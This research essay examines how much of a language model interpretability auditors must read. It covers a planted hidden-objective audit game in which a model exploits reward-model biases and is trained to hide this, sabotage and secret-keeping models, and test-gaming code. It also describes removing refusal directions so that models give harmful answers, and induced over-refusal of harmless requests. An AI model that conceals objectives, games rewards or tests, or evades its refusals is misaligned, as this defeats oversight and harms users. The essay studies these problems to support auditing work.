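Of the four kinds of safety question, existence questions depend least on the unread part of the model. If researchers intervene on the model itself, use activity from comparable inputs, and see a specific change that random components don't produce, they can be fairly confident they have found a mechanism. The main remaining doubt is whether the intervention created what they saw. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over interventions that may activate "dormant pathways", which the model doesn't normally use. For example, a researcher who studied only the damaged GPT-2 would think the backup name movers normally contributed most to its answer.

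An answer about cause can be nearly as secure if it claims only that a mechanism contributed to a particular refusal. A claim that the mechanism was the whole cause is much less secure, because unread parts may also have contributed. If removing a component changes nothing, an auditor should put little weight on that result until she has looked for backup components.

The safest evidence about generalisation comes from running the whole model on random samples, since any hidden structure then has a chance to affect the output. A circuit can help predict where the model will fail, as it did with the repeated names, but those predictions also need testing. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that, in models of up to 4 billion parameters, circuits that are more consistent across examples of a task tend to be less specific to that task. Developers who remove a consistent circuit may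 therefore damage other abilities, while a more specific circuit may not cover the next example.

Reading only part of a model usually can't prove that a mechanism is absent. Researchers can rule out a mechanism in a tiny model, or among components they can list and test, but no current method can rule out hidden objectives in a large language model. For claims of absence, the commenter is right that a perfect answer requires an account of everything. An auditor can still offer strong evidence that a hidden objective is absent if she knows how often her search finds objectives that other people have planted.

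## How much had to be read to find a hidden objective?

An audit is easiest to judge when someone has planted the objective and knows what the auditors should find. In March 2025, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues) described an audit of this kind at Anthropic. One group trained a model with a hidden objective, and four teams who knew nothing about the objective tried to work out what was wrong with the model. Later that month, Lindsey and colleagues published circuits from the same model, so we can compare what people read to find the objective with what they read to explain it.

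### A model that plays to its grader

Developers often train chatbots using a reward model, a second network trained to imitate people's judgements. The reward model scores the chatbot's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward model makes systematic mistakes, the chatbot could learn to exploit them instead of giving the answers people want.

Marks and colleagues made up 52 such mistakes, which they called biases. For example, reward models supposedly score recipes higher for containing chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and score answers lower for recommending a visit to the doctor. A language model wrote articles, memos and paper abstracts about the biases and the imaginary Oxford study that discovered them. The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on these documents. They then used example answers and reinforcement learning to train it to exploit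 47 of the biases, and held back the other five.

The model also began exploiting the other five biases more often, which it would have had no reason to do if it had only learned 47 separate habits. In a second test, the researchers gave the model several news articles, one of which described a newly discovered bias, and asked a question about a different article. The model tended to apply the new bias in its answer, more so than when the article described the preferences of a group such as mathematicians. Versions not trained on the fictional documents exploited the biases much less.

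Under the paper's definition, a model has an objective if its behavior is consistent with pursuing that objective in a wide variety of settings, including ones outside its training. The definition doesn't mention internal mechanisms, so the researchers could establish that the model had the objective without reading any of its internals.

The model sometimes admitted what it was doing when asked, so the researchers also trained it not to. One of the 52 biases was a severe penalty for answers that acknowledge the influence of reward-model errors, and the reinforcement learning included attempts to extract a confession.

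### Four teams

Teams 1 to 3 received the model's weights and a sample of its training data. The sample included 4.5 million sequences of general text, about 70,000 example conversations, and about 10,000 high-scoring answers from reinforcement learning. About one in 10,000 of the general sequences, or roughly 450, came from the fictional documents. The organisers asked Team 3 not to use SAEs. Team 4, whose members came from outside Anthropic, could only send the model inputs and read its outputs.

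The teams began with an open-ended investigation. The organisers then planned to ask them to explain the model's odd habit of ending a poem with a verse about the poem itself, one of the five biases the organisers had held back. A team won if it traced the habit to the reward-model biases and listed more than 90% of them.

| Team | What it could use | What led to the objective | Hours elapsed | Researcher-hours |
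|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, SAEs | An SAE feature | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, data, SAEs | Odd behaviours and prefilled answers, then an SAE feature | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, but no SAEs | Prefilled answers and keyword searches of the data | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Inputs and outputs only | Nothing (it failed) | over 14 | over 70 |

The times measure how long a team took to discover that the model had learned about the fictional biases. Getting the full list was easy after that, because a team could search the data for more of the documents or ask the model to describe the Oxford study.

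A single researcher made Team 1's discovery by giving the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and going through the SAE features most active on the final full stop. After almost 200 features, the researcher reached one that responded to training passages about reward-model biases. Looking at the word "behaviors" instead would have led to the feature much sooner. Even so, the whole search took about as long as a trained reader needs to understand one attribution graph.

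However, 1.5 hours was the fastest time in a larger group, and the rest of that group needed another 31 researcher-hours. The organisers had planned a single team with SAEs, but this researcher, who was in New York, solved the problem before most of the team in California had woken up. The organisers then split the team in two. Team 1 consisted of the researcher and anyone who had seen the solution, and Team 2 consisted of everyone else.

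Team 2 started by chatting with the model and listing its odd habits. It found an SAE feature that was active when the model abruptly changed the subject, for example to recommend a film, and then examined similar features. One of these led the team to example conversations in which the organisers had accidentally left traces of hidden reasoning. The team used these traces to write the beginnings of answers for the model to continue (prefilling), which uncovered more habits. Finally, it put a list of the habits into a prompt, and the eighth most active feature on that prompt was about reward-model biases.

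Team 3 also prefilled the model's response with supposedly private reasoning that ended "I should remember not to mention", and sampled hundreds of continuations. Some mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the training data for those terms when a search for the names of two invented people found one of the fictional documents. This was partly luck, since the model that wrote the documents kept reusing the same names.

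Team 4 noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy at an average of 8.5 out of 10, but the team found fewer than 15% of the biases. Marks and colleagues think the team could have succeeded in principle, because the model describes the Oxford study when asked about it by name. But without the training data, the team couldn't rule out the alternative explanation that someone had trained each odd habit into the model directly.

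The comparison between Teams 3 and 4 is the most informative. Team 3 had the weights but used only the model's inputs and outputs, as Team 4 did, so the main difference in what they used was the training data. The comparison between teams with and without SAEs is much less clear, because Team 3's ten researcher-hours fall between Team 1's 1.5 and Team 2's 31. The teams also differed in size and background. Anthropic's plain-language account, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), calls access to the data crucial but advises against drawing strong conclusions from comparisons between the teams.

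### What the SAEs contributed

The organisers first thought that Team 1 had extracted knowledge hidden in the model. They later tried a much simpler method, semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query. With Team 1's sentence as the query and a small open-source model to compare meanings, the search ranked one of the fictional documents 20th. This search doesn't use the audited model, so it can't extract knowledge hidden there. The SAE feature may likewise have responded to Team 1's sentence only because both the sentence and the documents were about AI systems behaving badly.

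SAEs did better when the starting point was an example of the behaviour. If an auditor searches the training data with a recipe that strangely includes chocolate, she gets other recipes. But some of the features active while the model writes such a recipe are about reward-model biases. Nothing in the recipe's wording points to these biases, so in this case the SAE seems to reveal something that a search of the data would miss.

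Marks and colleagues found another short route with an SAE of one million features that they trained after the game. They looked at the marker that opens the model's turn in a conversation and found 83 features that were active there in more than 90% of 100 ordinary chats. Two of them were about reward-model biases. An auditor who asked which features are nearly always active when the model starts to answer would have had to read only 83 descriptions. But the researchers thought of this question after noticing that one of the bias features was often active at that marker, so it isn't clear that a blind auditor would have asked it.

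Both SAE teams found the objective through the training data. The passages that activated the bias features stated the biases outright, so the SAE in effect worked as an index to the data. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that a real objective would probably arise from many sources and might not be written down anywhere, so there might be no such passages to find. The fictional documents may also have made the features more distinct than they would be in a more natural case.

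Several behavioural methods worked despite the training against confessions. With Team 3's prefilled beginning, 11% of the model's continuations mentioned reward models or training on human feedback, and another 16% described specific habits such as adding chocolate. When the researchers had the model continue ordinary text about "the assistant" instead of a chat, 57 of 500 samples revealed important information about the biases. But adding random noise to the model's internal activity, which sometimes makes models reveal hidden information, worked less than 1% of the time.

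### The circuits behind three habits

Lindsey and colleagues trained a transcoder with 10 million features on the same model, using general text and the fictional documents but no conversations. One feature responded almost exclusively to passages about the Oxford study and its biases. They then gave the model 100 short questions and statements, each formatted once as a conversation and once as plain text. The feature was active in all 100 conversations but in only one of the plain texts, a request for a poem about Paris. One of the biases concerns poems. Five related features were each active in 19% to 100% of the conversations and at most 3% of the plain texts.

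The researchers conclude that training had made the biases part of the model's role as an assistant, so the model represented them whatever the user asked. They traced attribution graphs for three of the model's habits to find out whether the features representing the biases also affected its answers.

In the first case, the model was asked for a one-line poem and wrote one, then added four lines about the joy of writing it. In the graph for the first added word, the bias features and a group of poetry features together activated features that add something to a finished text. When the researchers suppressed the bias features, the probability of the extra verse fell from about 48% to about 12%. This is strong evidence that the bias features contribute to the habit. The remaining 12% or so could come from bias features that the researchers didn't suppress or from a different mechanism.

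In the second case, a user asked for the top law schools. The model listed five and then changed the subject. In 42% of 50 samples, it reminded the user to call the emergency services if they witnessed a crime, and in 56% it reminded them to vote. Suppressing the bias features reduced these figures to 6% and 0%.

### Chocolate in the soup

The third habit looked like another confirmation. A user asked for the best soup ingredient, in one word, and the model answered "Chocolate". When the researchers pushed the bias features below zero, the answer changed to "vegetables". An auditor who already suspected the reward-model objective could reasonably have stopped there, since the intervention had come out as she predicted.

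But in the attribution graph, the path from the bias features to "chocolate" was quite weak. Stronger paths ran from features for ordinary cooking, such as herbs, to "chocolate" without involving the bias features. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a direct habit of mentioning chocolate whenever food came up, alongside its general strategy of exploiting biases. This makes sense, because chocolate was one of the 47 biases that training had rewarded directly. The extra verse and the emergency call were among the five it hadn't rewarded, so they had to come from something more general.

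When two words are close in probability, even a weak path can change which one comes first. Pushing features below zero removes their contribution and also works against the word they normally support. The change to "vegetables" therefore shows that the bias features can influence the answer, but not that they are the main reason for it.

This matters most for someone who wants to fix the model. Developers could remove the bias features, check that the extra verse had gone, and still have a model that puts chocolate in soup. They would have identified the hidden objective correctly but been wrong to assume that removing it would remove every behaviour it explained.

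Anthropic's plain-language account, published two weeks before the circuits, shows how easy it is to stop too early. It describes a model that adds chocolate to an omelette recipe. Anthropic turned the bias features on and off and concluded that they are "causally responsible". That may be true, and the omelette case could differ from the soup case. But a reader would probably take it to mean that the features were the whole cause, which the soup graph suggests this kind of experiment can't establish.

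The attribution graph was useful here because it showed paths that nobody had asked about. An auditor can benefit from this without reading the whole model. After confirming that a suspected mechanism contributes to an answer, she can ask how much of the answer it accounts for and look at the strongest other paths on the same graph. The result would still apply to only one prompt and would omit whatever was in the error nodes.

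### Did anyone need a circuit?

No team needed a circuit to find the objective. Two teams used lists of active features, and the third didn't use the model's internals. Lindsey and colleagues traced circuits in a model whose objective they already knew.

The researchers discuss this kind of advantage in the same paper's section on whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it gets its answer. They asked Haiku for a calculation that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by five, which the model can't work out directly, and told it that the user had got 4. The attribution graph showed that the model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 and presenting the result, 0.8, as the cosine. The researchers say they began this study "with a clear guess for what the result might be", and that it therefore doesn't represent harder audits in which nobody has a strong expectation.

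This applies at least as much to the hidden objective, though they didn't say so. They knew which documents the model had been trained on and which behaviours to investigate, and they had good reason to look for features about reward-model biases. An auditor without that knowledge would have had to pick out these features from 10 million, and to realise that a verse about writing a verse was worth tracing.

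The circuits weren't needed to confirm the objective either. Marks and colleagues had already confirmed it by showing that the model exploited biases it had never been trained to exploit. Similarly, in the cosine example, when the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model's working changed to match. That is good evidence that the working depended on the suggestion, and getting it didn't require reading the model's internals.

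The circuits showed two things that these tests couldn't. The model represented the biases in every conversation, including those where it behaved normally, and one habit had a second source. Once an auditor has found suspicious documents in a model's training data, a circuit can also help her determine whether they are responsible for a particular answer.

The game was easier than many real audits because a team could win by finding one hidden objective, without having to show that the model lacked a second. Team 4's 70 hours without a result would not have been good evidence that the model was harmless, because a search that usually misses hidden objectives will usually find nothing whether or not one exists.

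### Agents as auditors

Human teams can play a game like this only once, because they then know the answer. An AI agent can start afresh each time, so researchers can measure how often it succeeds. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools won the same game in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Anthropic found that interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to winning. It had also used this game to develop the agent, so the success rate may be lower on other models.

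A second agent held hundreds of conversations with models and found seven of ten planted behaviours. This result isn't directly comparable with the 42%, because the behaviours were different and the models weren't all as secretive. The agent also shifted the human work to reviewing the many potentially worrying transcripts it produced.

AuditBench gives a better comparison of tools because the same agent investigates each model repeatedly with each tool. The tool that raised the agent's success rate from 35.5% to 58% doesn't use the model's internals. Sheshadri and colleagues also tried five tools that read or alter the model's activity. These raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had received the milder training against confessing. On models that had learned from example conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%.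 On models given the stronger training against confessing, the tools lowered the success rate by three or four percentage points.

The model in the 2025 game had also learned about its objective from documents, so it probably resembles the group for which internals helped most. Team 1's success may therefore not carry over to models that acquired an objective another way.

One group of models had a planted bias against AI regulation. With chat alone, the agent identified it in only one of 16 runs. With SAE features, it succeeded in eight, because features about regulation and criticism of government led it to the right idea. It succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activity in words, but in 15 with a tool that simply tried many prefilled answers.

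Another group of models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving them. The SAE gave the agent a good clue, features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and didn't work out what the models were doing. Sheshadri and colleagues repeatedly found that the agent failed to make use of helpful tool outputs, which they call the "tool-to-agent gap". This is another form of the comprehension bottleneck, because someone or something still has to turn a list of features into the right question.

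### Secrets and saboteurs

Researchers can test the tools one at a time on models that hide something smaller than an objective. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three types of model to use a secret while denying that they had one. The first type gave hints about a secret word, the second followed an encoded instruction in the prompt, and the third tailored its advice to a user of one gender while claiming not to know the user's gender. A smaller language model then had to guess the secret.

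When the researchers asked about the secret directly, the best methods were again forms of prefilling. With them, the auditor guessed the encoded instruction and the user's gender correctly more than 90% of the time. SAEs and another tool that reads activity improved on the conversation alone but did worse than prefilling. Almost nothing worked for the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so its activity may contain no trace of it. The tools that read activity did better on ordinary requests, which the model needed the secret to answer. An auditor who plans to read only a small part of a model therefore has to look while the mechanism is active, and it may not be active when the auditor asks about the secret directly.

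The study also shows how planting a secret can make it too easy to find. In an earlier version, the researchers trained two of the three types of model almost entirely on conversations involving the secret. This biased the models' activity towards it, so the tools that read activity did unrealistically well on the secret word. The researchers corrected this by adding ten times as much unrelated conversation. A similar effect may partly explain why the bias feature was active in all 100 of Lindsey and colleagues' conversations, because the model's later training rewarded it for exploiting the biases wherever it could. Cywiński and colleagues expect that secrets that arise more naturally could be spread more widely through a model and harder to read.

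Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the methods that Anthropic uses before releasing a model. A person working with an automated agent examined five models and identified the three that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company, without flagging the two harmless ones. Including harmless models is an improvement on the 2025 game, in which there was always something to find. But five models are too few to measure reliability. A method that catches only 37% of saboteurs would still catch all three about 5% of the time, and one that wrongly flags 78% of harmless models would clear both about as often. The researchers also hadn't trained the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing, so finding them was easier than finding a hidden objective.

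### Behaviours that nobody planted

All of these studies used behaviours that researchers had planted. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) instead examined odd behaviours that nobody had planned. In one case, the model Gemma made a mistake in a piece of code, apparently because two parameters had misleading names. If that explanation is right, renaming the parameters should prevent the mistake, which anyone can check by editing the prompt and rerunning the model.

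The researchers automated this. One system sampled 30 answers to each prompt and looked for unexpected behaviour. An agent then tried five to 15 changes to the prompt to find the cause. This produced thousands of cases in which the effect of a change was known. The researchers showed other agents a transcript and a proposed change, and asked how likely the change was to alter the behaviour. Some of these agents could also use an SAE or one of two tools that describe a model's activity in words. All three tools had been useful in earlier games with planted behaviours.

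None of the tools improved agents' predictions over reading the transcript alone, and the result was the same for two audited models and three families of predicting agent. The tools' output usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the agent could already see those in the transcript. The output almost never showed whether that part of the prompt had caused the behaviour.

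This is the most direct evidence so far that success with planted behaviours may not carry over to unplanned ones, but it has limits. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes or unusual choices in a story, and a concealed objective might leave a clearer internal trace. The study also tested only tools that read activity. It didn't test attribution graphs, which trace how one feature affects another, the information the agents were missing. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating any causal claim from the tools they tested as no more than suggestive, and checking it where possible by changing the prompt or the model's activity. They also point out that most case studies in Anthropic's system cards don't compare the tools with reading the transcript alone, so it is generally impossible to tell how much the tools added.

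## How much must be read to check a refusal mechanism?

Refusal is easier to investigate than a hidden objective because anyone can watch a model refuse. But someone checking a refusal mechanism may want to know what triggered a particular refusal, which components control refusal in general, or whether the model will refuse requests that nobody has tried. One graph can explain much of a particular refusal, but it is much less useful for predicting how the model will respond to an untried request.

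### What triggered this refusal?

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, and it refused. Haiku will advertise either product alone. Mixing them produces chloramine, a toxic gas, but the request doesn't mention this, so the model has to infer it.

Haiku's refusals usually begin with "I apologize", so the researchers traced the graph back from the word "I". They found that features for a particular danger activate features for harmful requests in general, which then activate features for refusing. They bypassed the refusal by removing key features from Haiku itself.

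An auditor could have learned part of this without a graph, since Haiku will advertise each product separately, which already shows that the combination matters. But the model might have memorised that this pair of words calls for a refusal, in which case the example would reveal nothing about how it treats other hazards. The graph helps test this by showing whether the refusal passes through features that many harmful requests share. That evidence justifies an hour or two of reading, plus the interventions. The auditor still can't conclude that nothing else contributed, partly because self-repair can hide a second route.

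The researchers suggest that a model learns about many kinds of harm from its original training text, and that later safety training forms the chain by connecting them to refusal. Features for particular dangers, such as backdoors in software, respond mostly to ordinary text, while the general features respond mostly to conversations in which someone makes a harmful request. Feature sets trained only on ordinary text contained very few refusal features. If the hypothesis is right, a model might represent a danger accurately and still not refuse, because safety training never connected that danger to refusal.

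### Which components control refusal in general?

An influential answer came from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and computed

*r* = *μ* − *ν*

where *μ* is the model's average activity on the harmful instructions and *ν* is its average on the harmless ones. They did this at every layer, for each of the formatting tokens that follow the instruction, and kept the one direction that worked best on a separate set of prompts. To remove the direction, they replaced the activity *x* at every layer and token with

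*x* − (*x* · *r̂*)*r̂*

where *r̂* is *r* scaled to length 1. To strengthen it, they added *r* to the activity at one layer.

They tested 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but with the direction removed, they refused far fewer and often wrote harmful answers. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless instructions too. One model declined to list yoga's health benefits because yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

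Getting this result didn't require reading a circuit, only averaging activity on a few hundred prompts and then intervening. But even in 2024, the control was incomplete. On 159 harmful requests from another benchmark, an equivalent change to the weights made Llama 2 models give harmful answers 61% to 80% of the time without their standard system prompt, but only 4% to 23% of the time with it. For Qwen models, the rate was about 75% to 84% with or without the system prompt.

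Later work found more than one direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched directly for directions that control refusal instead of averaging over prompts. They looked for directions whose removal makes a model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones, and whose addition makes it refuse harmless requests. They found whole cones of them. A cone contains every direction of the form

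*λ*₁*b*₁ + *λ*₂*b*₂ + … + *λ*ₙ*b*ₙ

where the *b*s are at right angles to each other, no *λ* is negative, and at least one is positive. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, though directions from the larger cones often worked less well.

The infinitely many directions in a cone aren't necessarily separate refusal mechanisms, because even directions at right angles can interact. Removing one sometimes weakened another in later layers. The researchers therefore adopted a stricter test, under which two directions count as independent only if removing either one leaves the other equally present in the model's activity at every layer. Several directions still passed. In one small Gemma model, removing four or more of these together got past refusal more often than removing the 2024 direction. The researchers also found inputs that suppressed one of the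 new directions, so it can be changed through the model's input as well as by editing its internal activity. They cannot rule out that other parts of the model also control refusal.

Lindsey and colleagues reached a similar view by tracing circuits. They started from a general feature for harmful requests and followed its prompt-independent connections back to features for specific harms and forward to features for refusing. They then generated attribution graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts and ranked the features by average influence. Several dozen features were consistently influential when Haiku refused, and these were strongly connected to each other. They fell loosely into several groups, which suggests that the mechanism is more complicated than a single yes-or-no classifier.

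Reading 200 graphs by hand at one to two hours each would take 200 to 400 hours, whereas the ranking leaves a few dozen features to label. However, the ranking uses average influence, so it favours components that take part in most refusals. A mechanism responsible for one refusal in 200 would appear in about one of the graphs, and its average influence would be tiny however strong it was there. An auditor would badly want to know about such a mechanism if it were the only thing that stopped the model from answering some rare kind of request, but it would probably rank too low to be labelled.

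### Causing refusals and preventing them

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters each. The categories included hate speech, professional advice, questions too vague to answer, and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The researchers computed a direction for each category in the same way as Arditi and colleagues. The directions differed considerably, with typical similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

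Adding any one category's direction had much the same effect. In Gemma, it made the model refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts and 93% of harmless ones. But in 27 of 33 combinations of model and category, removing one category's direction stopped fewer than a quarter of the refusals in a mixed set of harmful prompts. Removing a direction built from all 11 categories stopped 70% to 87%.

A direction that can cause refusals may be unnecessary for most of a model's refusals, so an auditor who only tried adding directions could easily have concluded that any one of the 11 controls refusal. Joad and colleagues' work on SAE features suggests why. They found a small core of features that many categories share and a long tail of features specific to one or a few. Strengthening the core features may be enough to make a model refuse almost anything, while the tail affects the kind of refusal it gives.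 *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) similarly separates refusals due to missing knowledge from refusals for safety. Adding the direction for either kind generally made models refuse more and changed the reason they gave, although the increase was large in Llama models and smaller in Gemma models.

Controlling a model's refusals also doesn't guarantee that it behaves safely. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) studied how models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts, where refusing to engage can itself be harmful. They computed a refusal direction from general instructions, excluding any about suicide or self-harm, and found that it contributed to refusals of distressed people in the two models that refused most. Removing it made the models engage more, but the replies weren't reliably safer and in several cases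 were riskier. Instructions developed with clinicians reduced both refusal and risk. Measuring only refusals would have missed this difference in risk, though here too the scores came from AI judges.

### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a refusal can depend on that reasoning. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested this on a distilled DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters that normally refused all 100 of their harmful test requests. They steered the model away from refusal and varied the reasoning it answered from.

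| Steering during the answer | Reasoning | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original | 39% |
| Yes | None | 70% |
| Yes | Written under steering | 94% |
| No | Written under steering | 48% |

Steering worked much better when the researchers removed the original reasoning, so that reasoning must have helped maintain the refusal. New reasoning written under steering led the model to answer nearly half the requests even after the steering stopped. Refusal in this model therefore depends on both its internal activity and its written reasoning.

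This makes even one refusal take longer to trace. A graph built from the first word of the answer would treat the reasoning as part of the input. It might lead back to a sentence in the reasoning that calls the request illegal, but an auditor would need more graphs to find out why the model wrote that sentence. Reading the reasoning would be much quicker, but Yang and colleagues didn't test whether particular arguments in it caused the refusals, and they studied only one fairly small model.

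They also found that it can be hard to tell whether a model has refused. In 50 hand-labelled responses, searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" caught only 36% of the refusals, while a specialised classifier caught 84%. An intervention could appear to prevent refusals when it has only changed their wording, so researchers have to check how they detect refusals before trusting the mechanism.

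### Why did a refusal not start?

A person who wants to explain a refusal can trace it back from its first word. If the model should have refused but didn't, there is no refusal to trace. She can trace the words the model wrote instead, but the resulting graph will show only active features, and the model may have failed to refuse because a refusal feature was inactive.

Suppose a refusal feature activates only when its input is above 2. On one prompt, features for danger contribute 5 and other features contribute −4, so the total is 1 and the feature stays off. On another prompt, nothing contributes and the total is 0. The feature is missing from both graphs, but on the first prompt the model came close to refusing, and an auditor would want to know what stopped it.

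Lindsey and colleagues encountered this problem in a harmless setting. Haiku has "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default in conversations, and features for familiar people and topics suppress them. Haiku answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but apologises when asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name. The researchers identified the suppressed features by comparing the two prompts.

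The comparison helped explain why Haiku, when asked to name a paper by a well-known AI researcher, named one that he hadn't written. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, probably because Haiku recognised his name, and they were suppressing the "can't answer" features. When the researchers turned the "known answer" features down far enough, Haiku declined to answer. But interventions on these features generally had to be very strong to have interesting effects, so the researchers think they found only part of the mechanism.

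Ameisen and colleagues expect such pairs of prompts to be important for many investigations. These pairs work well when an auditor already has a similar prompt that the model does refuse. Without one, she has to choose among tens of millions of inactive features, nearly all of which are unrelated to the request.

A separate problem is that the method freezes the attention patterns, so a graph can't show why information failed to move from one word to another. Lindsey and colleagues ran into both problems when they studied a case in which Haiku began to answer a dangerous request before refusing. The graphs explained the words it wrote, mostly as copying and grammar, but not why it didn't refuse sooner. The researchers suspected that attention had failed to combine the dangerous topic with the fact that the user was asking for instructions. They tested this by switching on a feature for the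 complete request. Haiku could then refuse immediately, but only if they let the attention patterns change. When Haiku eventually refused by itself, the key mechanism again seemed to run through attention and didn't appear in the graphs.

Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, offer a way to find suppressed features without testing every inactive one. They compared activity on refused and harmless prompts to select 50 candidate features in each of five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They removed each candidate and counted how many refusals turned into answers. Between 78% and 100% of the candidates in each model had a statistically significant effect, and removing the most important one reversed 82.5% of the refusals tested.

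They gave each feature the score

drive × suppression × criticality

Drive is how strongly refused prompts push the feature towards activating, suppression is how strongly other active features hold it down, and criticality is the share of refusals that depend on it. Drive and suppression are measured relative to the average for the model's other safety features, so they can be negative. A feature well below average on both can score as highly as one well above average on both, so a reader needs to look at the separate values.

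Swain and Dutta also compared refused requests with reworded versions that asked for the same thing and got an answer. In the reworded versions, suppression of the highest-scoring features was two to four times as strong, and their activity fell by up to 80%. Amplifying the suppressing features without changing the prompt made the models answer more often, while amplifying random features did not. This is good evidence that suppression causes some failures to refuse, and that a graph of active features would leave out part of the explanation. However, the search starts with features that are more active on refused prompts than on harmless ones, so it can find a safety feature that works on some requests and fails on others, but would miss one that was never active on any prompt in the sample.

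### Will refusal hold on inputs nobody has tried?

If researchers had a complete circuit for the bleach and ammonia refusal, with no error nodes and with the attention patterns explained, they would know exactly why Haiku refused that request. But a new request would activate different features and produce different attention patterns, so they still couldn't be sure Haiku would refuse it.

A complete account of the whole model would cover every request in principle. The weights already do, since they describe exactly what the model computes, but developers can't tell from them whether the model will fail to refuse some harmful request. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 20 tokens. A readable account would help people reason about these prompts, but showing that the model refuses every harmful one would still require something like the compact proofs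 for models that find the largest of four numbers. Such a proof would also need a formal definition of a harmful request, which nobody has.

Testing can't provide such a guarantee either, because a model that passes every test in a sample may still fail on an input that a determined attacker finds. But unlike any circuit available today, a test involves the whole model, including the inactive features and the attention. Claims about untried inputs should therefore rest mainly on tests, including tests by people who try hard to make the model fail.

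Reading part of the model can improve those tests. After studying when Haiku switched from answering to refusing, Lindsey and colleagues correctly predicted that a further change to the prompt would delay the refusal.

Reading can also show that failures have different causes. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that a model can represent a request as harmful even when something has suppressed its refusal. In the failure that Lindsey and colleagues studied, Haiku began to answer a request that it apparently hadn't yet recognised as harmful. A monitor that looks inside the model for signs of harm might catch the first kind of failure but would probably miss the second. Developers who know about both can write tests for each without first reading the rest of the model.

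## How does each approach change the amount people must read?

A rough calculation shows how much the amount of reading differs between the two approaches. The number of features and the reading time per graph come from the work on Haiku. The other inputs are illustrative guesses, so only the rough size of the results is meaningful.

### A reading budget

Haiku's replacement model has 30 million features. If a person spent one minute on each, reading a few passages that activate it and writing a label, labeling all of them would take 500,000 hours, or 250 person-years at 2,000 hours a year.

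A large company could pay for that, but the readers would finish with a list of labels and would not have examined any interactions between features. Spending one second on each of the 450 trillion possible pairs of features would take more than 60 million person-years. Most pairs never interact, so nobody would have to read them all, but reading the interactions would probably take much longer than reading the features.

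One minute is also too short to find out what a feature does. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an older online dialogue between researchers, one speaker points out that a model may have many neurons that respond to French text and that they can't all do the same job, so the label "French" probably misses much of what makes each one useful. Another speaker describes a whole paper about one attention head in GPT-2 small. The paper's explanation accounted for 77% of the head's effect on the model's predictions, but a more specific version accounted for only 30% to 40%.

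On the other hand, 30 million may overstate how much there is to understand, because the number depends on the tool. In their review of circuit research, Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. But attribution graphs for the same task show something like a lookup table, with separate features for different combinations of inputs. A tool that preserved the helix might leave people with much less to read.

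For question-driven reading, let *Q* be the number of questions. For each one, an auditor spends *h* hours forming a hypothesis, reads *k* graphs at *g* hours each, and spends *v* hours on checks. The total is

*Q* × (*h* + *k* × *g* + *v*)

If a researcher spends ten hours forming a hypothesis, 20 hours reading ten graphs and 20 hours on checks, each question takes 50 hours. Twenty questions take 1,000 hours, or half a person-year. If only a quarter of the graphs are usable, as on Haiku, the researcher has to read 40 to get ten, and the total rises to 2,200 hours. The table shows the totals under other assumptions.

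| Assumption | Hours for 20 questions |
|---|---|
| Every graph is usable | 1,000 |
| A quarter are usable, and the others take just as long to read | 2,200 |
| A quarter are usable, and she gives up on the others after half an hour | 1,300 |
| A quarter are usable, the others take just as long, and checks take 40 hours instead of 20 | 2,600 |

Even the highest of these totals is about half of 1% of the time needed to label every feature. At 50 hours per question, the auditor could answer 10,000 questions in that time. The 1,000 hours give her answers to 20 questions, based on about 200 prompts. The 500,000 hours would give her a catalogue of every feature, but she would need to do more work to answer any question with it.

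The one-quarter figure is also an average, and failures may be more common on the prompts she cares about most. If she is studying disguised requests, where error nodes are common, she could read 40 graphs and find none usable.

### Where the saved work reappears

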